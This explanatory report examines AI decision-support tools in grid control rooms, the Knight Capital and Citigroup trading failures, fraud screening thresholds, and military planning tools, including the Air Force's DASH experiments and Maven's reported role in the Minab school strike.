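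Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes an assistant made up of several agents, which are programs that plan a series of steps and call other software to carry them out. One agent schedules generation. Another uses a weather forecast to simulate a hurricane and work out which equipment could fail and how the outages might spread. Language models coordinate the agents and explain the results, but established engineering programs produce all the numbers. Argonne tested GridMind with several language models on standard grid models, not in a control room, and reports that it consistently gave correct results.

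In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026), Picault and Goubet of RTE show in more detail how such a connection works. They have given language models access to RTE's PowSyBl software through 34 tools, for tasks such as loading a network, running a load flow or listing exceeded limits. In the workflow they propose, a planning agent breaks a request into steps and the user approves the plan. Other agents then load the network, define a failure, run the analysis and retrieve the results. The MCP server keeps the modified network in memory between calls because each step depends on the previous one. It can also export the work as a script, so an engineer can rerun the calculation without the language model. An agent has completed such studies on standard test grids and on RTE's full-size grids, but RTE has not yet measured how often it succeeds.

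### Why the solver has to produce the numbers

A language model produces text that is likely given its training and prompt. Power flows on a grid must satisfy physical equations at every node, and they change whenever a switch opens or closes.

Suppose 300 MW flows between two substations over three parallel lines. In a DC load flow, each line's share depends on its reactance x, a measure of how much it impedes alternating current:

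flow on line i = 300 × (1/xᵢ) / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + 1/x₃)

Three parallel lines with reactances of 1, 2 and 2 split a 300 MW flow into 150, 75 and 75 MW. If the third line trips, the first two carry 200 and 100 MW. This overloads the first line if its limit is 180 MW.

A current language model can do this sum easily. On a real grid, it would need the reactance and status of every line and would have to solve thousands of simultaneous equations. A load-flow solver does this the same way every time, and engineers can check its method, so there would be little reason to prefer a language model's figure even if the model could match the solver.

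But a solver's precise answer can be wrong if its data is out of date. If the third line tripped ten minutes ago and the stored data still has it in service, the solver will report 150 MW on a line that is carrying 200. According to Khuhro, PNNL said at a 2026 conference panel that real-time agents need guaranteed fresh data, because stale data leads to invalid answers and could contribute to cascading failures.

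PNNL also described mistakes in how language models request data. A model may use the wrong query language despite instructions, or request classes of data that don't exist. Many utilities describe their equipment with the Common Information Model, a standard vocabulary with a fixed class for each type of thing, such as a circuit breaker. A request for a nonexistent class will often produce an error, which is harmless if the software reports it. It would be worse if the request ran, found nothing, and the assistant told the operator that there were no overloads. PNNL's remedy is to keep one well-governed set of data in the standard vocabulary, and to have the agent rerun the contingency analysis on any action it recommends.

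Mistakes can also enter after the solver has finished. A contingency analysis may produce more results than a language model can process at once, so RTE's server first filters out the less important ones. A badly designed filter could remove an important result. The model could also misstate a correct figure in its summary, which is a good reason to show the solver's output next to the explanation.

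Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* that small errors can spread when several agents rely on each other's output. Their survey of power systems and three other fields also finds a gap between what benchmarks test and what operations require. GridMind's results come from benchmark tests on standard grid models.

### What grid companies use now

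| Tool | What it works on | Status | Whose account |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridOptions | Next day | First deployment, with a fixed shortlist | TenneT and partners |
| California outage review | Mostly next day | In production | OATI, the vendor |
| Topology optimisers at 13 grid companies | Mostly planning, a few within the day | Partly developed or operating | NESO |
| ERCOT battery and demand forecasts | Two hours to a week ahead | In use | ERCOT |
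| eGridGPT | Live events, as intended | Prototype | Its developers |
| GridMind | Operators' questions, as intended | Tests on standard grids | Argonne |
| RTE's PowSyBl agents | Grid studies | Preliminary tests | RTE |

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) has the most advanced language-model system in the table. Owners of power stations and lines ask CAISO for permission to take equipment out of service, and staff check whether the grid can manage without that equipment. According to Khuhro, CAISO receives more than 500 new generation requests and 200 new transmission requests a day. Reviewing a day's requests takes about 40 hours of staff time, or between three and four minutes per request.

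One agent goes through the next day's outage requests every night. It checks how each outage appears in the grid model and how it would affect the market, compares it with past outages, and flags anything unusual. Another agent answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources. A third monitors critical outages continuously and raises alerts as conditions change. Human reviewers see the evidence and make the decisions.

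Each night the system processes more than 500 requests in under eight minutes, about one second each. This figure comes from Khuhro, a senior vice president at OATI, which built the system with CAISO and sells the underlying product. Khuhro attributes the results to a presentation by CAISO's Gopakumar Gopinathan, which makes them more credible than an ordinary sales claim, but the account still comes from the vendor. The figure also measures only speed, and Khuhro doesn't report how many of the 40 staff hours the system saves or how many risky outages it misses.

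When someone at the panel asked how to test for missed events, the answer was to compare the AI with conventional methods and keep people as a backup. The comparison is a good idea, but people are a weaker safeguard if they mainly read what the software has flagged, which is roughly what they have to do for it to save time.

Khuhro's description of all this as AI in a live control room fits the monitoring agent, although there are no performance figures for that agent. The description fits the eight-minute review less well, because the review runs overnight and finishes before the reviewers start their day.

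NESO's count of 13 grid companies also calls for caution. Its team interviewed nine grid companies and six vendors and took the rest from published material. The survey describes the optimisers as "partially developed and operational", but also as confined to test environments or limited control-room support. Usually a support team runs the software and advises the operators. No tool in the survey handles thermal, voltage and stability limits together, automatically and at scale. Most tools are also not integrated with the live control system, so vendors have to maintain a separate copy of the network model, which is another place where data can go out of date.

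The savings may still be worthwhile. NESO cites a North American tool that saved $100 million in congestion costs. For Britain, it estimates that considering two or three switching actions together could save another 1–3%, worth up to £75 million a year. That figure is 3% of the roughly £2.5 billion Britain spent on balancing the grid in 2023/24, and 1% would be £25 million. University studies have suggested that the cost of relieving constraints could fall by up to 50%, but with more simultaneous switching than a control room could carry out. The survey recommends that NESO introduce a DC tool for overloads by March 2028 and a full version by 2036.

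Of the tools in use with published details, ERCOT's battery and demand forecasts come closest to regular real-time support. The shortest-range forecasts cover the next two hours in five-minute steps and update every hour. They show what is likely to happen, and the operator alone decides how to respond.

### The Genesis Mission

The US Department of Energy launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. By October 2026, its first-year total was 297 projects across all fields, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The department wants AI to make grid decisions up to 20–100 times faster in planning, operations and interconnection (connecting new power plants and large customers).

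Arizona State University leads the project that sounds closest to control-room work. Its AI would quickly assess strains on the grid, such as extreme weather or a change in demand, and suggest solutions to operators, according to KJZZ's *ASU researchers to lead team that wants to build AI* (2026). ASU News' *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (2026) adds that grid operators will work with the team on practical tools. PNNL lists further projects on grid resilience, uncertainty in planning and operations, and faster simulation of very brief electrical disturbances. GridMind also supports a multi-laboratory project within the Genesis Mission. These are research awards, mostly from the second half of 2026, so it is too early to expect results from a control room.

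A larger award went to a grid foundation model, a general-purpose AI model of the grid that others can adapt to particular tasks. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* gives the goal as one billion scenarios in 24 hours, or about 11,600 a second. A control room that runs 9,000 contingency cases every five minutes averages 30 a second. The three-year project mainly concerns planning for new demand, but a model that fast would appeal to operators too.

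Using a learned model would also break the rule that a solver produces the numbers, because the model predicts the answer instead of solving the equations. NESO notes that such models are extremely fast once trained, but less accurate on data unlike their training data and fragile when the network changes. That is a serious weakness in an emergency, when the network has usually just changed. A safer arrangement would use the learned model as GridOptions uses DC load flow, to narrow down the options before a full solver checks those that remain.

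## How are financial operators warned, and what stops a runaway system?

Most of the new grid software gives advice for a person to act on, but trading software already sends orders itself. A faulty program can send hundreds of orders a second, so firms and exchanges have several safeguards. Some work automatically, and others depend on somebody noticing an alert.

### From the trader's screen to the whole market

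An order meets these controls roughly in this sequence:

| Control | Who or what acts | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | The firm's software | Before the order leaves the firm |
| Real-time monitoring | The trader and a separate risk team | Alert within 5 seconds, then however long people take |
| Kill switch | Usually a person at the firm | At once, after someone decides to use it |
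| Price band on one stock | The exchange's software | In the US, a 5-minute pause after 15 seconds at the limit |
| Market-wide halt | All the exchanges together | In the US, 15 minutes after a 7% or 13% fall, and the rest of the day after 20% |

For trading firms in the EU, Article 15 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. It also requires a throttle that switches a trading system off after a set number of repeated executions and keeps it off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

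Article 16 requires the trader in charge of an algorithm, and a risk team that does not report to that trader, to monitor it in real time. It also sets the five-second limit on alerts. Exchanges have the same limit under the FCA's *Article 12 General monitoring obligations*. The limit covers the detection, computing and display stages of the time budget. For the human decision and its execution, the firm only has to act "as soon as possible".

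Article 12 of the regulation requires a kill switch ("kill functionality"). A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all exchanges. It must also know which algorithm and which trader sent each order, so that it can cancel one algorithm's orders without cancelling the rest. The switch can't undo trades that have already gone through.

Exchanges run the price bands and trading halts. For large US stocks, the band is normally 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. These controls protect the market more than the firm, since a firm can lose heavily while prices stay inside the band. European exchanges set their own circuit breakers. Markets Media reports that ESMA, the EU's markets supervisor, has sent the European Commission draft rules to make their practices more consistent.

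The articles on firms have changed little. Britain kept the text after leaving the EU, and ESMA was still applying Articles 15 and 16 in February 2026.

### Knight Capital: 97 e-mails and 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost control of one of its order routers. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the US Securities and Exchange Commission's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

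The router split large "parent" orders into small "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. Knight was adding code for a new retail programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

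On the eighth server, the flag therefore switched on Power Peg. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in the program without retesting Power Peg, so the function now sent child orders without stopping.

The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, about $10 million for every minute the router ran.

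From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 e-mails to a group of Knight staff, naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had 89 minutes to find the bad server. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The wording may not have helped either, since Knight wanted Power Peg disabled. The SEC thought Knight could have prevented the event by including the messages in its monitoring.

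When trading began, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building in an account that held trades the system couldn't match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit. The monitoring tool didn't show limits or raise automatic alerts, fell behind when trading was heavy, and couldn't stop orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop tied to that limit would have acted within about a second.

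Knight's technology team left the router trading while they looked for the fault. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers started running Power Peg as well. Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. That was probably its worst omission once the market had opened, because staff didn't need to understand the fault to disconnect the router.

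In a smaller accident in October 2011, one of Knight's desks had generated quotes from leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send bad orders. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for the 2012 failure (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013), a small amount compared with its trading loss.

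### Citigroup: 711 warnings, 18 of them visible

Citigroup's London broker had many of the controls that Knight lacked. On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader there wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

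The trader checked the total, but in the one field that was wrong. A price feed was down, so the software substituted a price of −1. It multiplied 58 million units by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, exactly what the trader expected for a $58 million sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with the first 18 in view and the others filling another 39 screens. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 hard blocks among them, which a trader can't override. The rest were soft blocks, which can be overridden. The trader could either cancel everything or override all the soft warnings together, and overrode them without scrolling down. The only warning about the basket's total value, called the wave notional, was at the bottom of the list. Because of the missing price, it read "Wave notional cannot be found".

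The FCA's figures show what happened to the 349 orders in the basket:

| Outcome | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the execution system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The hard blocks caught any order for a single stock above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The other 291 orders were each below both limits, so $196 billion went through. None of these blocks limited the basket's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on total value since 2013. Its limit was $4 billion by the time of the accident, and it would have cancelled the entire London basket. A final pop-up showed the trader the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

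An incident in November 2020 helps explain this. Another trader on the desk dismissed the same kind of pop-up, then found that an order was trading strangely slowly. That trader told Citigroup that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Earlier that year, Citigroup's own auditors had found that nobody was monitoring whether traders had good reasons for overriding soft limits in this system.

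### Fourteen minutes with the alerts on screen

Citigroup's alerts were about as fast as the EU rule requires. In the six seconds from 08:56:40, the system raised 284 of them, one for each incoming order above $25 million. But the team that normally watched them was on leave and had handed over at 08:48 to a desk whose main job was serving outside clients. That desk did not escalate any of the alerts. When European share prices fell, its staff rang other trading desks and read newswires to find out why, although the explanation was in their own monitoring system.

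Another team independently monitored for disorderly trading, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. Those 226 alerts covered most of the value of the suspended orders. The team e-mailed the covering desk at 09:31, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

The trader eventually found the mistake at 09:07, when a risk screen that should have shown a position of plus $1.075 billion showed minus $800 million and falling. The trader went back to the order and, after several attempts, cancelled it at 09:10:30. The orders were live for roughly 14 minutes, of which the trader took ten to notice the mistake and more than three to cancel.

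Citigroup had by then sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount, and it lost $48 million. The damage would have been much worse if the execution algorithm had not spread the selling over the day. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, which would not be enough to trigger a market-wide halt in the US.

One of the automatic controls suspended trading in a stock whose price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders, and the FCA says it would have suspended more at 5%. The two regulators fined Citigroup almost £62 million in total.

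Disabling a control can also disable the alert it triggers. In January 2021 Citigroup switched off some duplicate checks in its order router, and a software bug disabled others, including the check for repeated orders. That May, the router began sending orders for one stock at about 600 a second, and Citigroup's monitoring staff got no alert. The exchange noticed at 14:27, and Citigroup had stopped the router by 14:45, after 1,066,493 orders, the Prudential Regulation Authority reports. At about 600 orders a second, the fault had been running for around 12 minutes before the exchange noticed.

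### Limits that a trader can't click through

The 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, which coincided with Citigroup's order, led ESMA to review firms' pre-trade controls. The resulting guidance, ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), isn't binding, but it describes what national supervisors should look for, and much of it would have helped in London or at Knight.

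ESMA treats hard blocks as compulsory and soft blocks as strongly recommended. A limit that a trader or trading desk can override does not count as hard, and traders must not get round a hard block by splitting an order. Overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as retyping the order. Retyping would have given the trader who entered 58 million in the wrong box another chance to pick the right one. Several soft blocks together should also alert the monitoring staff.

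ESMA says firms should apply value and volume limits to the parent order, to each child order, and to the running total of the child orders. The limit on the running total is meant to catch loops in an executing algorithm, which was the fault at Knight. ESMA also says an IT department can't act as the independent monitor because it lacks the powers and tools to challenge a trader. Knight's technology team handled the incident mostly on its own.

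A hard block also stops large orders that a firm does want to send. Article 15 therefore allows temporary exceptions for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it. So the software blocks the order by default, and someone other than the trader who wants to send it has to approve an override. In London, the same person entered the order, checked it and dismissed the warnings.

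The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, has also pushed firms to depend less on a person noticing mistakenly large trades. In August 2020 it wrote to firms about the importance of automated preventive controls, including hard and soft blocks on large trades. That November, Citigroup's auditors tested 31 controls in the business that later sent the $444 billion basket. Only three were automated and only eight were preventive, and the auditors rated 61% of the 31 as effective. In January 2022 the regulator complained that Citigroup's self-assessment did not cover how far it still relied on manual controls, or which ones most needed automating.

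It is less clear how well other firms do. The FCA reviewed a group of algorithmic trading firms and found that most understood their obligations but that compliance varied significantly, according to *FCA: Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, a summary by the law firm CMS.

### AI that tells the algorithm what to trade

The failures at Knight and Citigroup involved conventional software. According to ESMA, some firms now use neural networks, reinforcement learning and generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders, often with no human intervention. A bad signal can therefore reach the market as a well-formed order.

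ESMA asks firms to consider this when they set their pre-trade limits. A limit on order size works the same way whether the order came from a neural network or a typing mistake, so it is a useful safeguard against models that nobody fully understands. It is less useful against a model that sends many modest orders in the wrong direction. Limits on positions and on market and credit risk have to catch those.

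Firms must retest an algorithm after a material change, but a model that recalibrates itself may change slightly every day. ESMA warns that these small changes can add up to a material one that nobody has tested. It also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

If software sets the price, timing or quantity of an order, ESMA counts it as algorithmic trading and these rules apply, even when a trader must authorise each order before it goes out. The definition excludes software that only points out an opportunity, as long as the execution is not algorithmic. The EU AI Act does not currently classify AI-based algorithmic trading as a high-risk use.

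### Alerts about market abuse

Firms also have to look for market manipulation, such as orders that a trader places to move the price and means to cancel. This monitoring is much slower. Under Article 13 of the EU regulation, an automated surveillance system must cover all of a firm's orders and have alerts ready by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day where manual work is involved. Staff check an alert against the firm's other trading and report anything suspicious to the compliance team, which decides whether to notify the exchange or the authorities.

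A simple surveillance system applies fixed rules, such as flagging any trader who cancels more than a certain share of large orders. A machine-learning system scores each pattern of trading by how unusual it is, or how closely it resembles past abuse, and raises an alert above a threshold. With either system, a lower threshold catches more abuse but gives analysts more innocent cases to read. The regulation requires firms to review how well their system minimises both false alerts and missed cases at least once a year, but it sets no acceptable rate for either.

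Missing alerts are hard for a firm to notice, because an analyst with nothing to review can't tell whether the day is quiet or the surveillance has a gap. In 2022, the FCA fined Citigroup's London broker £12.6 million for significant gaps in its trade surveillance.

### Scoring a payment in ten seconds

Fraud screening uses the same kind of score but must produce it much faster. A bank trains a model on past payments that it knows to be fraudulent or genuine. For each new payment, the model uses details such as the amount, whether the customer has paid this person before, whether the phone or computer is familiar, and what else has recently gone into the receiving account. It outputs a score, which the bank can convert into an estimated probability of fraud. The software then lets the payment through, blocks it, or refers it to an analyst.

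Where to put the thresholds depends on what each mistake costs. Take a £1,000 payment, and suppose that the bank bears the whole loss if it is fraudulent, that blocking a genuine payment costs £20 in complaints and staff time, and that a review costs £5. If p is the probability of fraud and the analyst is always right, the expected costs are:

- **Let it through:** p × £1,000
- **Refer it:** £5
- **Block it:** (1 − p) × £20

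Letting the payment through is cheapest when p is below 0.5%, and blocking it is cheapest above 75%. In between, the bank should ask an analyst.

The ten-second limit on instant payments in euros is too short for a review, though. Without the analyst, blocking and releasing a payment cost the same on average when p is 20 / 1,020, or about 2%, and the software should block everything above that. If 100 payments each had a 3% chance of being fraudulent, an analyst would release about 97 and stop about three, while the software alone would block all 100. Without time for review, it makes sense to block many payments that are very probably genuine. The costs are invented, but this effect doesn't depend much on them.

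The threshold also falls as the payment gets larger. For a £100 payment it would be about 17% instead of 2%, so a bank that uses one cut-off for every payment will be too strict with small ones or too lenient with large ones.

Banks can gain some time by showing a warning or asking questions before the customer confirms the payment and the ten seconds start. Such a warning is a soft block, which a customer can click through as easily as Citigroup's trader did. Since October 2024, UK law has also let a bank hold a payment for up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. That gives an analyst plenty of time, but it may delay a genuine customer who is waiting to complete the purchase of a house.

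Review also needs enough people. If a bank handles 2 million payments a day and refers one in a thousand, its analysts get 2,000 cases. At six minutes each, that is 200 hours of work, or about 27 people reviewing cases for a full seven-and-a-half-hour shift. Most of the referred payments will be legitimate because fraud is rare. The bank can refer fewer payments, but then it has to let more fraud through or block more honest customers.

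Blocking also affects what the model can learn. When fraud gets through, the victim usually complains and the bank can add the case to its training data. But if the software blocks a genuine payment and nobody investigates, the bank may record it as prevented fraud, and the next version of the model will be more likely to block similar payments. Analysts can correct this by reviewing a random sample of blocked payments afterwards, when the ten-second limit no longer applies.

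## What has AI done to the speed and quality of military decisions?

Software now takes seconds or minutes to produce plans and target lists that used to take military staff between 15 minutes and several days. It is much harder to tell whether the decisions have improved, because an armed force may not learn for months that it chose the wrong target, and may never publish what it learns. The most detailed public figures on quality come from a few short US Air Force experiments. Public evidence on wartime use comes mostly from press reports about an investigation that the Pentagon has not released.

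### From sensor feeds to an approved strike

The best-known military decision-support tool is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir makes for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts find objects of interest in drone footage, according to *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026).

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. Maven identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and proposes courses of action, which are alternative plans stating who does what, when and by what means. After a strike, it can process damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. It also helps to move a proposed strike through the chain of command for approval, according to a 2024 Pentagon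 release cited in Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer says commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems.

Forecast International's *AI in Iran* describes the many stages of the older process. An intelligence staff builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. A specialist matches targets with weapons, and a lawyer advises the commander, who decides. Other staff turn the results into a war plan, and then into orders for up to two days ahead. Maven shortens several of these stages, but unlike a Patriot air-defence battery in automatic mode, it doesn't fire anything.

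Forecast International considers "AI targeting system" a misleading name for Maven, because only some of its parts are AI. Since late 2024 these have included Claude, a large language model from Anthropic, which the Pentagon later barred after a dispute over military uses. Forecast International believes Claude coordinated other parts of the system and did not recommend targets directly, but admits its account of Maven's structure is partly speculative.

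### Ten plans in eight seconds

The Air Force tests planning tools in a series of experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In DASH 2, held in July 2025, battle managers had to choose the best available weapon system for destroying an identified target. Six companies and one military team watched them do this without AI, then built tools to help them. The final demonstrations compared people using the tools with people working without them, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*.

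The main published results from DASH 2 and its successor, DASH 3, are:

| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, speed | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 2, quality | No figure | "On par" with people, but not all plans workable |
| DASH 3, speed | About 19 minutes | Under a minute |
| DASH 3, viable plans | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

The DASH 2 speeds come from Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme behind the experiments. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software produced plans about 400 times as fast as the staff. Claude also said the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", while the official release described the software's accuracy as on par with human performance.

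Both statements could be true, since people make unworkable plans too. The release gives no error rate for the human teams, so "on par" could mean that the software and the teams were both good or both poor. The developers had only two weeks to work on the software, and in the only case for which the release gives percentages, 70% of its recommendations were valid. A single change to an algorithm would have raised that share to more than 90%.

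The general described the errors as subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather, and a reviewer needs time and expertise to catch them. If checking one plan takes two minutes, checking all ten takes 20, longer than the staff needed to write three of their own. But if any sound plan will do and 70% are sound, the reviewer will find one after checking 1.4 plans on average, which takes about three minutes. The tool therefore saves a lot of time when the commander needs one workable plan quickly, and little or none when the staff want to check every option.

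Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Checking one problem's solutions at two minutes each would take about ten hours. Nobody will do that during a battle, so the software's ranking determines which few a person sees. GridOptions, the Dutch grid tool, has the same issue when it cuts millions of possibilities to a few dozen plans.

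Hurried review also lets more errors through. In a set of 100 plans, 70 of them sound, a reviewer who approves every sound plan and catches 80% of the flawed ones will also approve six flawed plans, about 8% of all those approved. If time pressure cuts the catch rate to 50%, the reviewer will approve 15 flawed plans, or about 18%. These catch rates are invented, but the example illustrates why human approval is a weak guarantee unless someone has measured how well the human checks.

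### What 97% viable means

DASH 3, in September 2025, was harder. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain had to produce full courses of action, not just match weapons to targets. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's official account, reports that 97% of the best software's plans were judged viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those made by people.

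Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* adds an interview with Colonel John Ohlund, who led the effort. The Air Force evaluated the plans itself. Neither account defines "viable", gives the number of plans, or explains whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Henley lists the factors the tools considered, including risk, fuel, time, force mix and routes. A plan could satisfy all of those constraints and still be a poor choice, for instance if it used scarce missiles on an unimportant target.

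The human score of 48% needs just as much caution, because experienced planners would probably do better on familiar problems. Ohlund said the organisers deliberately took the operators outside their normal training, gave them an hour and put them under pressure. Most knew Air Force operations in the air, but the problems also involved the sea, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The experiment also used unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data operators normally use.

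The 97% figure comes from one software tool. Its developers had reformatted the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form the algorithm could use. The time of under a minute excludes that work, which someone would have to repeat in a real operation whenever the guidance changed.

Reporting only the best tool's score also overstates the software's performance. Suppose six tools each had an 85% chance of producing a viable plan, and judges scored 30 plans from each. The highest of the six scores would average about 93% by luck alone. The published accounts don't give the other tools' scores, so readers can't tell how much of the 97% was luck. A fairer test would compare the average tool with the average crew, or retest the best tool on new problems.

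The simulation also could not fully include weather, so people introduced some effects by hand, such as closing an airfield. The general's example of a subtle error in DASH 2 involved weather, so DASH 3 only partly tested whether the developers had fixed that kind of mistake. Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations (plausible but false output).

Even with these problems, the gap between 48% and 97% is too large to dismiss. Ohlund's explanation is also plausible. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but people forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure, while the best tools retained everything. Real staff also have to absorb new information in a hurry. If a tool reaches 97%, a hurried reviewer who catches only half the errors would pass 1.5 bad plans for every 97 good ones, so better software can improve quality more than slower review can.

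The published scores are for people and software separately, but the Air Force intends them to work together. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Neither account gives the time it took to turn an 80% solution into a finished plan.

Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing an executable plan. If all 13 steps took equally long, doing this one instantly would shorten the whole process by about 8%.

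The Air Force reported another two-week run in September 2026. This time an officer of the Space Force, the US military's space service, led a crew that included Air Force battle managers, according to Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. The Air Force Research Laboratory had built software that let competing companies' tools run in one test environment. Elizabeth Frost, the laboratory's lead for the experiment, said workload data supported the view that air and space operators face similar decisions. She added that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's mental capacity. Edwards gives no figures for speed, accuracy or workload, so this run adds little evidence on whether the plans have improved.

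### Maven in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. Pigman reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that after three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Chatham House quotes him as saying that people would always make the final decision on whether and when to shoot. This keeps a human in the loop but leaves open how much that person checks before deciding.

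A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but the time spent on each could have been longer because many people can work in parallel and planners had probably prepared much of the first day's list in advance. If a careful check takes 30 minutes, reviewing 1,000 targets takes 500 hours of work, or about 63 people working an eight-hour shift. Reviewing 300 to 500 targets a day would take 19 to 31 people. A large military can easily find that many reviewers, but it has to choose to assign them, and it needs more as software generates targets faster.

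Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks the military did not allow enough time to review targets. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Feldstein calls the review windows "exceedingly small" and predicts mistakes as a result. The Pentagon has published no review times that would confirm or refute this.

Feldstein also argues that leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking US forces in late November. It would be unfair to blame Maven for that, since nobody designed it to choose the war's aims. But the number of targets struck is a poor measure of decision quality, because it doesn't show how many were the right targets or what destroying them achieved. The Pentagon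 and Palantir declined to comment to Pigman on Maven's performance, and Chatham House noted in March that the extent of its use was unclear.

### The strike on the school in Minab

Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, southern Iran, on the first day of the campaign. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, while Iranian officials put the toll at more than 175. The mission attributed the strike to the United States and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

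*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that an initial US military inquiry also found that US forces were probably responsible. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." O'Connor notes that the Pentagon had not released its findings as of 26 November.

The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base. The fence separating them was built some time between 2013 and 2016, according to a *New York Times* analysis cited by Forecast International. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. A US intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. These last details come from a US press report of 19 September 2026, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarises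 in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026).

Bloomberg investigated the strike and spoke to people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes's account of the findings, military records still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Maven recommended attacking it on the first day. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The military's specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site beforehand, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon launched a programme to reduce civilian harm in 2022, with plans to map where civilians were in real time, but ended it in 2025.

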